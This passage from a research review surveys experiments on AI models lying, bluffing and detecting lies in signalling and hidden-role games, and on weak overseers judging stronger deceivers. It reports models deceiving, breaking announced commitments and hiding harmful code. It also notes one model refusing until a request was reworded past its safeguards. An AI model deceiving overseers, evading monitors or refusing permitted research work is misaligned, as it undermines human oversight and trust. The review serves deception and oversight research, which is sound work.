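Reasoning models can describe much more of the game than their reports suggest. In a further test, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told each model how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries are. With a bias of 0.04, there are four intervals, each 0.16 wider than the one below, so the boundaries are at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. A model that cut the scale into four equal parts would put them at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75.

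This table gives the percentage of messages that stated a correct interval.

| Model | Bias 0.01 | Bias 0.04 | Bias 0.08 | Bias 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98 | 99 | 96 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 80 | 65 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 28 | 41 | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 41 | 45 | 20 | 21 |
| Each of the four standard models | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the reasoning models used the equilibrium without this hint. They seemed to understand the game, since they correctly gave both players' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions. The standard models did so in 39 of 60.

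The researchers conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium but tend not to. They also acknowledge that playing it would not have helped the sender. The hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of the 32 combinations of model and bias. A model that ignored the equilibrium may therefore have been unwilling to use it, or may have had a better policy.

A second test checked whether the models were calculating the intervals or just following the hint. The prompt gave a number of intervals that was too high by two, which made the task impossible. With a bias of 0.04 and six intervals, for example, the lowest interval would need a width of −0.23. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of messages, depending on the bias. No other model did so in more than 2 percent. GPT-5.5 mostly followed the false number and sent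 labels such as "Interval 9".

This is good evidence that Gemini sometimes checked the number against the game. The evidence for the other reasoning models is weaker. The formula for the boundaries is standard, as Hasani Balyani and colleagues note, so a model could have reproduced it from its training texts.

Stating an equilibrium interval also differs from reasoning to a high level. Away from the top of the scale, even a level-10 sender's reports reveal the state exactly, while equilibrium senders hide part of it. The hint therefore tested whether models could solve the game as theorists do. How many steps they can take when they exaggerate remains unknown.

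The original analysis missed this ability because its decoder took the first number in each message and put all these numbers on one scale. This worked when the messages were plain numbers. But after the hint, some messages named an interval by its label and others by its endpoints, so the decoder read "Interval 7" as 7 and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. With a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated a correct interval in 80 percent of its messages, but the original analysis found only two intervals and an information score of 0.170. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, they found six intervals and a score of 0.540, close to the equilibrium value of 0.529.

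The percentages in the last table avoid this problem because they come directly from the text. Hasani Balyani and colleagues counted an interval as correct if it matched the equilibrium to within 0.005 and contained the true state. Researchers who estimate a sender's depth through a fitted decoder need a similar check, or they may mistake a misreading for shallow reasoning.

### Readiness to lie

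Most experiments on lying by language models measure how often a model deceives, which depends on its willingness as well as its reasoning. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models with a scene from a hidden-role game. Each model read an invented transcript and learned that it was the secret leader of one side. The other players then demanded to know which side it was on. It could admit the truth and probably lose, or lie and perhaps win. The game had a law against lying, but the next president could pardon offenders.

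All 38 models lied at least once. This shows that lying is widespread among models when a game rewards it, but not how readily any one model lies. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 trials per model. A model that lies 10 percent of the time has a 96 percent chance of lying at least once in 30 trials, but only a 19 percent chance in 2.

The test can't measure depth either, because truth and lies alternate from level to level, as in the prize game with two boxes.

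Taylor and Bergen studied whether models deceive without being asked to, using two-by-two games in which models could send a message about what they would do. According to Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026), in *Four Bridges*, models with stronger reasoning misrepresented their intentions more often. Models that reason better may therefore be more prone to lie, at least in these games. But a player with only two actions has only one false action to announce, so the message again doesn't show how many steps of reasoning the model took.

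In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models broke announced commitments in 56.6 percent of one-shot scenarios. However, the experimenters assigned the announcements, so the models never chose what to tell the others. A model could gain by breaking its commitment with only one step of strategic reasoning, in which it expected the others to keep theirs and chose its best response.

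In a later experiment, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds. In each round, every model wrote a private plan, wrote its own announcement of what it would do, and then acted. In groups of identical models, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 percent of its announcements in a game about splitting a restaurant bill, but 15.3 percent in one where the reward depended on the least effort any player made. Claude Opus 4.6's rate ranged from 0 to 61.9 percent across the six games, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 10.2 to 98.6 percent.

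In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaches followed the model's private plan, so these lies were probably deliberate. But a plan to announce one action and take another could come from any odd level of reasoning, unless the plan also records what the model expects the others to believe. Some of the lies weren't selfish. In the restaurant game, Llama usually announced the expensive meal and ordered the cheap one, which saved the whole group money.

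The size of a lie does not by itself show how many steps a model reasoned. In Seyedin, Yun and colleagues' (2026) *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, models could promise to put tokens in a shared pot and then contribute fewer than they promised. Alibaba's Qwen Plus made 143 explicit promises and broke 13.3 percent of them. But the game lacked a bias like the one in Crawford and Sobel's, which fixes how much each extra step of reasoning should add to a message. A promise of 15 tokens followed by a contribution of 0 could therefore come from a shallow or a deep reasoner.

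### When the others know that someone is informed

Casey and colleagues recently found evidence that models deceive more or less depending on what other players know. In their game, four models choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a model that doesn't have to share it, and the fourth is a "death room" where a model loses a point. One model secretly learns which room is dangerous. The researchers don't tell it to deceive, but they do tell every player to maximise its score, and they describe the information as secret in the prompt.

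The informed model acted deceptively in 73 percent of runs. The rate was 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra and 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include staying silent and proposing the dangerous room to another player. They classified the behaviour as a false statement about a room's safety or about what the model knew in only one of the 392 runs.

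The researchers then told all the players that one of them had the information, without saying which player it was. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90 percent to 0, and Claude Opus 5's fell from 100 percent to 18. Yet the number of runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of those 42 the informed model denied having the information.

Casey and colleagues suspect that direct pressure was the main cause of the increase in honesty, since the uninformed players seemed to ask more often who knew the answer. A model that simply answers questions truthfully would become more honest when asked more often, without predicting anyone's beliefs. A deeper reasoner might also become more honest, because silence becomes suspicious once the others know that somebody has the answer.

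The number of steps a model takes may also depend on its opponents. The forum post *So Long Sucker* reports that, in a series of 162 games, Gemini 3 Flash often persuaded weaker models to hand over their chips to an "alliance bank" for safekeeping. When four copies of Gemini played together, this scheme disappeared and they took turns instead. Gemini may have judged that copies of itself would not fall for the trick. Or the copies may have made different proposals from the start, so the game took another course before any of them needed to judge how deeply an opponent reasons.

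### Telling the truth to someone who expects a lie

In a game with two messages, deceiving by telling the truth is the clearest sign of a second step of reasoning. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) tested for this with stories about a burglar who asks which of two rooms contains an expensive object. In the simple version, the model should point to the wrong room. In the harder version, a friend warns that the burglar knows about this plan, so the model should point to the right room because the burglar will look in the other one.

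Hagendorff also used a version with labelled boxes and reported the percentage of deceptive answers. The results are from July 2023 and are now of historical interest.

| Model and prompt | Room, simple | Box, simple | Room, harder | Box, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90 | 98 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 98 | 100 | 12 | 62 |
| ChatGPT, step by step | – | – | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | – | – | 70 | 73 |

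ChatGPT seems to have treated the harder tasks like the simple ones and kept lying, which no longer worked. GPT-4 often made the same mistake in the tasks about rooms, but did much better when Hagendorff asked it to think step by step about everyone's intentions and beliefs. So it could do more than its first answers suggested, as it could in number games.

Even the harder task requires only one step from the information in the story. The friend has revealed what the burglar expects, so the model only has to find the best reply. Kader and Lee's preliminary questions similarly gave a model the opponent's choice in advance. A model could pass the harder task without being able to work out for itself that a burglar might expect a lie.

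*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that each story's prompt told the model what the other person knew and gave it a goal that called for deception. The tasks therefore measured whether the models could deceive, but not whether they would choose to on their own. When Hagendorff replaced the burglar with an ordinary visitor and removed the goal, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave deceptive answers in only 17 percent of tasks on average.

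Some newer tests would count a player who deceives by telling the truth as honest. In a card game from *The Point of No Return* (2026), players put cards face down and claim that they are all of a certain rank. The test labels a play deceptive only if at least one card doesn't match. But under the usual rules of such games, a player gains when an opponent challenges an honest claim. A player could therefore bluff by making honest claims look suspicious to provoke challenges.

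*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) has a similar limitation, because it models the listener as someone who believes nearly every statement. This is a level-0 receiver, whom a speaker can mislead only by lying or leaving something out.

*Four Bridges* classifies a clear warning about the death room as honest, regardless of what the sender expected. This is a reasonable rule, but players doubted many of these warnings. A sender who foresaw that doubt could have told the truth to send another player into the wrong room.

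Poker is a more natural test of bluffing. In *Readable Minds* (2026), models playing long sessions developed detailed pictures of their opponents only when they had memory that lasted between hands. Models without expert knowledge of poker reached the same measured level of reasoning about opponents, but their deception was less precise. Skilful bluffing may therefore depend as much on knowledge of the game as on extra steps of reasoning.

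Instructions to reason more deeply may not help small models deceive. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) had vision-language models play a game in which one player knows which of two boxes contains a reward and tries to mislead the other through speech, movement, gaze and facial expression. Telling the models to consider the other player's beliefs, or not to, did not reliably produce the expected change. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most had trouble producing coherent signals, so the result probably does not apply to larger models.

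### An experiment that could identify a sender's depth

Hasani Balyani and colleagues want to test the models next in a setting where vagueness is advantageous. That would help separate inability from unwillingness, but measuring depth also requires receivers who reason at different depths, each responding in a way that makes a different report the most profitable for the sender.

Suppose the state is 0.3 and the bias is 0.1. The experimenter describes one of three receivers to the model, and the receiver then acts as described.

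| What the receiver does | Receiver's action | Best report | Loss from reporting 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every report | report | 0.4 | 0 |
| Expects a sender who thinks reports will be believed | report − 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Expects a sender who foresees that correction | report − 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.04 |

A model that only adds the bias to the state would report 0.4 to all three receivers. One that is honest on principle would report 0.3 each time. A model that adjusts but can take only two steps might report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, while one that can take all three would report 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The descriptions mention what the receiver expects but not how much it subtracts, so the model has to work out each step itself. A fourth prompt with no description would show what the model does by default.

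The states should be low enough that even the deepest-reasoning sender's report stays below the top of the scale. The prompt should present the payoffs in a table without naming the bias, as Wang, Spezio and Camerer did, so that a model can't find the level-1 report by adding two numbers from the text. The experimenter could also ask the model what action it expects the receiver to take, but in separate runs, because asking for a prediction can make a model reason more deeply, as it did in the inspection game.

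A model that reports the truth to everyone may be unable or unwilling to exaggerate. An experimenter could help distinguish the two by asking the model, outside the game, to calculate which report would earn somebody else the most. The experimenter could then use the two-box prize game to test for truthful deception, if the model is told whether the receiver believes messages or assumes the opposite.

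If a model passed these tests, the experimenter could replace the descriptions with records of each receiver's past reports and actions. The model would then have to infer how many steps the receiver takes, as it would with a real overseer.

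## How deeply models reason when they judge lies, and what happens when the liar is stronger

The experiments with the graded lying game tested language models only as senders. The statistical program that Hasani Balyani and colleagues used as the receiver could correct a regular exaggeration without a model of why the reports were too high. An overseer seldom learns the truth often enough to calculate such a correction, so it has to judge a message partly by reasoning about the sender.

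### From the words to the speaker's purpose

A listener can first consider what a statement says and whether it fits the known facts, then what the speaker believes, and then what the speaker wants the listener to believe and why.

*AVCORP* (Saad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Avalon, a game in which a hidden minority of players sabotages the group's missions. In one example, a two-player mission fails, and one player accuses another, who deflects. The deflection contains no clear claim to check. But a saboteur knows who caused the failure, so any uncertainty it expresses about that is false. The listener infers that the suspect wants to keep things vague to delay the accusation.

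In the graded lying game, a level-0 receiver takes the speaker's words at face value. A level-1 receiver sees that the speaker hopes to be believed and corrects for it. A level-2 receiver also considers that the speaker may have expected this correction.

Saad and colleagues argue that effective detection must consider how the speaker intends to influence the listener. That is too strong as a general rule, since a mission record or a receipt can expose a lie without any thought about the liar. But it fits equivocation, which models seem to prefer and fact-checking rarely catches. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, another game with hidden saboteurs, and found that models mostly equivocated and told few outright lies.

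Older models could follow nested beliefs in familiar stories but not reliably in new ones. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a test in which the model must judge what one character thinks another believes. GPT-4 passed the original version but sometimes failed when researchers reworded it.

### Cues that need no strategic depth

A listener can also look for verbal habits that go with lying. This takes no strategic reasoning, because the listener needs only a correlation between certain words and certain speakers. Eye-tracking played a similar role in Wang, Spezio and Camerer's experiment, where the senders' gaze gave away the true state.

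In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such habits in Werewolf, a game where a few players are secretly wolves and the others try to vote them out. They collected 5,404 public statements from 150 games that 12 models played in Chinese. Some roles have special duties that affect how a player talks, so the main comparison used only ordinary wolves and ordinary villagers.

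Wolves used more words that express certainty and more that express uncertainty, but both differences were tiny. For certainty, the difference was about 0.07 matches per 100 words, or one extra match in roughly 1,350 words, which is much longer than any single speech because the platform cut speeches off at 240 characters. Wolves also seemed more emotional, but that difference fell from 0.139 to 0.002 without the Chinese word for "too", as in "too much of a coincidence".

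Human raters who did not know the speakers' roles found clearer differences. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated wolves 0.42 points higher for excessive defensive explanation and 0.32 higher for presenting themselves as trustworthy.

Cui and colleagues then gave five language models single statements, with two labelled examples from each side, and asked which side the speaker was on. The models were right 60.8 to 70.2 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such judgments are useful but weak evidence. If four of 12 players are wolves and a judge is right 70 percent of the time about players on each side, a player it flags as a wolf is one only 54 percent of the time.

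The cues may also have little to do with lying. A simple classifier based on character patterns in the text was 88.1 percent accurate at separating wolves from ordinary villagers, but it was 89.8 percent accurate at separating those villagers from honest players with special roles. It could evidently learn how players in each role talk without detecting deception. Cui and colleagues did not check whether each statement was true, although wolves can state facts and villagers can make honest mistakes.

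Models can notice a difference in speaking style without acting on it. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) found that model listeners could tell which speakers had a more restricted range of language but did not trust those speakers less. It found no reliable effect on votes.

### A bias towards believing

Several studies have found that models tend to accept what they read. Researchers call this truth bias and measure it as the share of messages that a judge labels true, whether or not they are. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes earlier research in which chatbots labelled almost everything true, even when the prompt was meant to make them suspicious.

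In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025), four models, including GPT-4o mini, also leaned towards "truthful" when given a simple prompt. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made them call more texts deceptive, but no style of prompt improved results consistently. Larger models were not notably more accurate either. More reasoning seems to have made the models more suspicious but not much better at telling lies from truths.

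Believing everything can be sensible when most messages are true, as it was for the rational receivers in Crawford's model, so a model with truth bias may behave like a level-0 receiver without being one. A better test is whether the model believes less when it has reason to distrust the speaker.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, ran this test with 1,224 Werewolf messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. They showed each game to 40 versions of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 to 120 billion parameters. Each model took the place of a villager and rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). It then read the message and reported how far its opinion had moved, on a scale of the same length.

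The table gives the average changes when the accuser was a wolf, which the models did not know. "Trusted" and "distrusted" refer to the models' own earlier ratings.

| Parameters | Accused: accuser trusted | Accused: neutral | Accused: accuser distrusted | Accuser: trusted | Accuser: neutral | Accuser: distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.58 | −0.48 | −0.56 |
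| 5–9 billion | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 | −0.73 | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| 10–29 billion | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.15 | −0.32 | −0.17 | 0.18 |
| 30 billion or more | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.43 | −0.25 | 0.47 |

The smallest models became more suspicious of the accused even when they already distrusted the accuser, and the accusation made them less suspicious of the accuser. When the largest models already distrusted the accuser, they barely changed their opinion of the accused and became more suspicious of the accuser.

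Yang and colleagues emphasise that trusted wolves were as persuasive as trusted villagers, with average shifts of 0.96 and 0.94. This is weaker evidence of gullibility than it seems, because a listener who trusts two accusers equally should respond to them equally unless their messages reveal that one of them is a wolf.

For a listener who considers the accuser's purpose, an accusation can make the accused look either more or less suspicious. Suppose the accused has a one in three chance of being a wolf, and that villagers' accusations hit a wolf 50 percent of the time, while wolves' accusations do so only 10 percent of the time. If the listener gives the accuser an 80 percent chance of being a villager, the probability that the accused is a wolf rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42 percent. If the accuser has only a 30 percent chance of being a villager, the same calculation gives 22 percent,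 which is below the original one in three, so the accusation should make the accused look more innocent.

The largest models' shift of −0.12 has the right sign but is so small that they may have ignored accusers they distrusted. They also made the opposite mistake when they wrongly distrusted a villager, as an accusation then made them 0.39 points more suspicious of that villager.

The study included no closed models from the leading companies. It also reminded each model of its earlier ratings, which may have kept the changes small.

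### A detector trained on nested beliefs

Saad and colleagues tried to teach a small model to reason about a speaker's intentions. Their collection, AVCORP, contains 250 games of Avalon with 5,000 statements. Each game has two saboteurs and three honest players, one of whom is the investigator. After every round, the investigator writes down

- reasons to think each other player honest or a saboteur
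- a level of suspicion for each, from minimal to extreme
- what each player believes
- what each strong suspect wants others to believe
- a public statement and a list of suspected saboteurs

Language models wrote every statement in the collection, and GPT-5.4 wrote the investigator's reasoning. Saad and colleagues used this material to train Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. One variant also learned to identify which of 37 tactics, such as deflection or cherry-picking, each speaker used.

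They tested the detectors on 25 games that they had kept out of training. The main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of named players who are saboteurs) with recall (the share of saboteurs named):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Games solved, of 25 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained Qwen3-8B | 18 | 0.882 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 0.800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 0.740 |
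| Untrained Qwen3-8B, same prompt | 12 | 0.717 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.680 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 0.620 |
| Naming all four candidates | 0 | 0.667 |

A game counts as solved only if the detector names both saboteurs and nobody else at the end. The trained model solved as many games as Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead in F1 comes from the games they didn't solve. Naming extra players can raise F1. Naming both saboteurs and one honest player scores 0.8, while naming one saboteur and one honest player scores 0.5. Naming every player would score higher than DeepSeek did. With 25 games, differences of two or three solved games could be due to chance.

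(Claude Opus 5.5 at first refused to continue in 16 of the games, because its provider's safeguards treated the request for a reasoning trace as an attempt to extract its reasoning. It answered every round after the researchers asked for a "report" instead.)

The training helped less with human players. Saad and colleagues used 20 games, totaling 82 rounds, that people had played under fuller rules. The detector that did best on the artificial games raised the F1 across all rounds from 0.43 to 0.58. It solved seven games, while the untrained model solved four with the same prompt and eight with a different one. They did not run the frontier models on these games, so the comparison with Claude and GPT covers only model-written dialogue.

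None of their comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning about what suspects want others to believe, because every trained version learned this step together with the other steps. The step also may not have made much difference. The investigator considers a player's intentions only after finding that player strongly suspicious, and the instructions require it to name all its strong suspects, so it has largely reached its verdict by then.

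The training reward for writing about intentions supports the same conclusion. It depended on whether the model wrote about the intentions of the right players, not on whether it described those intentions correctly. Saad and colleagues left this reward unchanged when they revised the others to favour correct judgements of who was honest and who deserved more suspicion. The revision raised the share of games solved by the variant without tactics from 33 to 64 percent.

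The detector may also have learned verbal cues. GPT-5.2 wrote most of the dialogue from assigned tactics, and only saboteurs could use some of these, such as "strategic fabrication". A detector that recognised how GPT-5.2 writes a fabrication could identify a saboteur without considering anyone's beliefs.

The mission results alone were enough to identify both saboteurs in only 12 of the 250 games. In the other 238, guessing at random among the pairs that fit the results would be right 29 percent of the time, but the investigator's original reasoning was right 93 percent of the time. The discussions therefore probably contain a lot of evidence, though votes and the leaders' team choices may account for some of the difference.

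Researchers could isolate the effect of reasoning about intentions by training two detectors on the same games and removing that reasoning from one detector's examples. They would then need to test both on games where the reasoning changes the answer, such as when a saboteur tells the truth because it expects not to be believed.

### The same models as liars and detectors

If one skill explained both lying and detecting lies, the best liars should also be the best detectors. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested five models as both sender and receiver. The sender played a role such as a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It was given 12 or 24 facts, half of which the receiver could pay to check. The receiver read the sender's message, chose what to check and estimated all the facts.

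Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are "largely inverse". The overall ratings for the two roles correlate at about −0.9 among four of the models, but including GPT-4.1 mini, which was poor at both, brings the correlation close to zero. The table gives the results with 12 facts.

| Model | Payoff as sender | Accuracy as receiver | Cost of checks | Payoff as receiver |
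|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 |

A receiver's payoff is roughly its accuracy minus the penalty for its checks. Accuracy hardly differs between the models, so the ranking of receivers mostly reflects the size of their penalties. GPT-4.1 mini came last because it checked too much, although its final estimates were about as good as GPT-5 mini's. These results are therefore weak evidence about which models can detect lies.

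GPT-5 mini doubted true claims more often than GPT-4.1 mini, scoring 0.22 compared with 0.05 on a measure that weights each claim by its importance. GPT-5 mini resembled the suspicious receiver in the graded lying game.

Mahmud and colleagues also repeated the game between Grok and GPT-5 mini as cheap talk, with claims that were free and unchecked. Grok fabricated and exaggerated much more. GPT-5 mini became more suspicious, but its estimates were still worse than in the other versions. It seems to have understood that the sender had more reason to lie, but not how much to correct each claim.

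### Stronger liars against weaker detectors

*Hoodwinked* (O'Gara, 2023) was an early test of pairings between unequal models. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played a game in which one player secretly kills the others, and the survivors discuss each murder and vote to banish a suspect. The more advanced model was the more effective killer in 18 of 24 comparisons. O'Gara found signs that this advantage came from more persuasive discussion rather than different actions in the game. The models are now obsolete, but the result shows why people worry about a weak overseer judging a strong liar.

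A weak receiver can still respond sensibly to a stronger persuader. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 over three rounds. Llama's beliefs moved in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the outcome depends on both sides' ability. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in strength into a chance of winning. For an overseer with rating G and an opponent with rating H,

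overseer's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent. An overseer wins 50 percent of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and 9 percent of the time against one rated 400 points higher. The researchers then compared these ratings with the model's general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

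In Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, five villagers tried to find one hidden killer. More capable models were better in both roles, but the villagers' rating rose faster with general ability than the killer's did.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 points of general ability add 75 points to a model's rating as a villager and 50 to its rating as the killer. If the two sides start evenly matched and the killer gains 400 points of ability, its rating rises by 200 and the villagers' chance of winning falls from 50 to 24 percent. If the villagers then also gain 400 points of ability, their rating rises by 300 and their chance becomes 64 percent. In this example, a killer that is much more capable than the villagers usually wins, but equal gains in ability on both sides favour the villagers.

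Debate favoured the overseer more clearly. Two models argued for opposite answers to a question, and a third judged which was right. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, models with greater general ability had higher ratings as judges but not as debaters. Engels and colleagues found similar patterns on two other sets of questions and mostly flat ratings on a fourth. Unlike the killer in Mafia, each debater has an opponent who can expose its mistakes, which may be one reason for the difference.

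Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which then checked a stronger one still, until the chain reached a target 400 points above the first overseer. Every step must succeed, so the chances multiply. With the best number of steps, the estimated success rate was 13.5 percent in Mafia and 51.7 percent in debate. These rates were predicted from the fitted lines, not measured in matches. A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, which makes the debate figure less encouraging. In both games, the predicted success rate generally fell as the gap grew.

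### A gap in ability is not a gap in depth

A higher Elo rating does not mean a model takes more steps of strategic reasoning, because a model can also win at Mafia by remembering the discussion better, writing more convincingly or making fewer mistakes about the rules. In another of Engels and colleagues' games, models hid harmful behaviour in code. More capable models succeeded more often, but only because more of their hidden code worked. When it did work, it was no harder to detect than working hidden code from less capable models.

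In number games, too, more capable models don't always reason more deeply. In Jia and colleagues' tests, the largest Llama model often had a lower estimated depth than the smallest. GPT-5 tracked its opponents' levels better than people did in rock-paper-scissors, which suggests that some capable models can choose a useful depth. However, that experiment involved no messages to believe or doubt.

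Models can also discuss nested beliefs without reaching a useful conclusion. In one of the Mafia games, a villager played by Gemini 2.0 Flash reasoned that if it were the killer, it would be behaving exactly as it was now. It then asked another player, who was the killer, what that player would do differently. The killer replied that the question felt like a trap. Both players reasoned about how they looked to others, but the villager still had no way to tell an honest player from a careful killer.

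Gaps in general ability and gaps in reasoning steps also lead to different predictions. With Elo ratings, a liar's chance of success always rises with its lead. In the graded lying game, a sender does best when it is exactly one step ahead and overshoots when it is two steps ahead. An experiment that varies only general ability cannot show this pattern, because it does not measure how many steps either side took.

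Alon and colleagues set how deeply both the deceiver and the victim reasoned when they tested their defences for a shallow overseer, but their players were programmed agents. None of the lie-detection experiments described above controlled the reasoning depth of both sides with language models as players. The graded lying game could be adapted to do so.

Suppose the bias is 0.1. The experimenter sets the sender's level by describing the receiver to it, as in the experiment proposed earlier for identifying a sender's depth. The experimenter also describes the sender to the receiver. A receiver told that the sender is honest should play level 0, and one told that the sender expects to be believed should play level 1. The experimenter can then give the greater depth to either the stronger or the weaker model.

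| Sender | Receiver | Receiver's error if only depth matters |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, level 1 | Stronger model, level 0 | 0.1 |
| Stronger model, level 1 | Weaker model, level 1 | 0 |
| Stronger model, level 2 | Weaker model, level 1 | 0.1 |
| Stronger model, level 3 | Weaker model, level 1 | 0.2, more than the sender wants |

If general ability mattered more, the weaker sender should gain little in the top row, and the stronger sender should gain in every other row. Pairing two copies of the same model at different reasoning depths would remove the difference in ability.

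The receiver must not learn the true state after each round, because it could then correct for the average exaggeration without thinking about the sender. The messages should also be bare numbers, so that neither eloquence nor verbal cues can affect the result.

The experimenter would need to check that each model played at its assigned depth. When the states are low, the experimenter can tell directly from the reports and actions. The models' written reasoning could be a second check, though the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide for overseers.

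A further experiment could remove the descriptions. Researchers would estimate each model's usual depth as a sender and as a receiver, then pair the models and test whether the difference in depth predicts who gains, after controlling for general ability. That would be closer to real oversight, where nobody tells either side how the other reasons.
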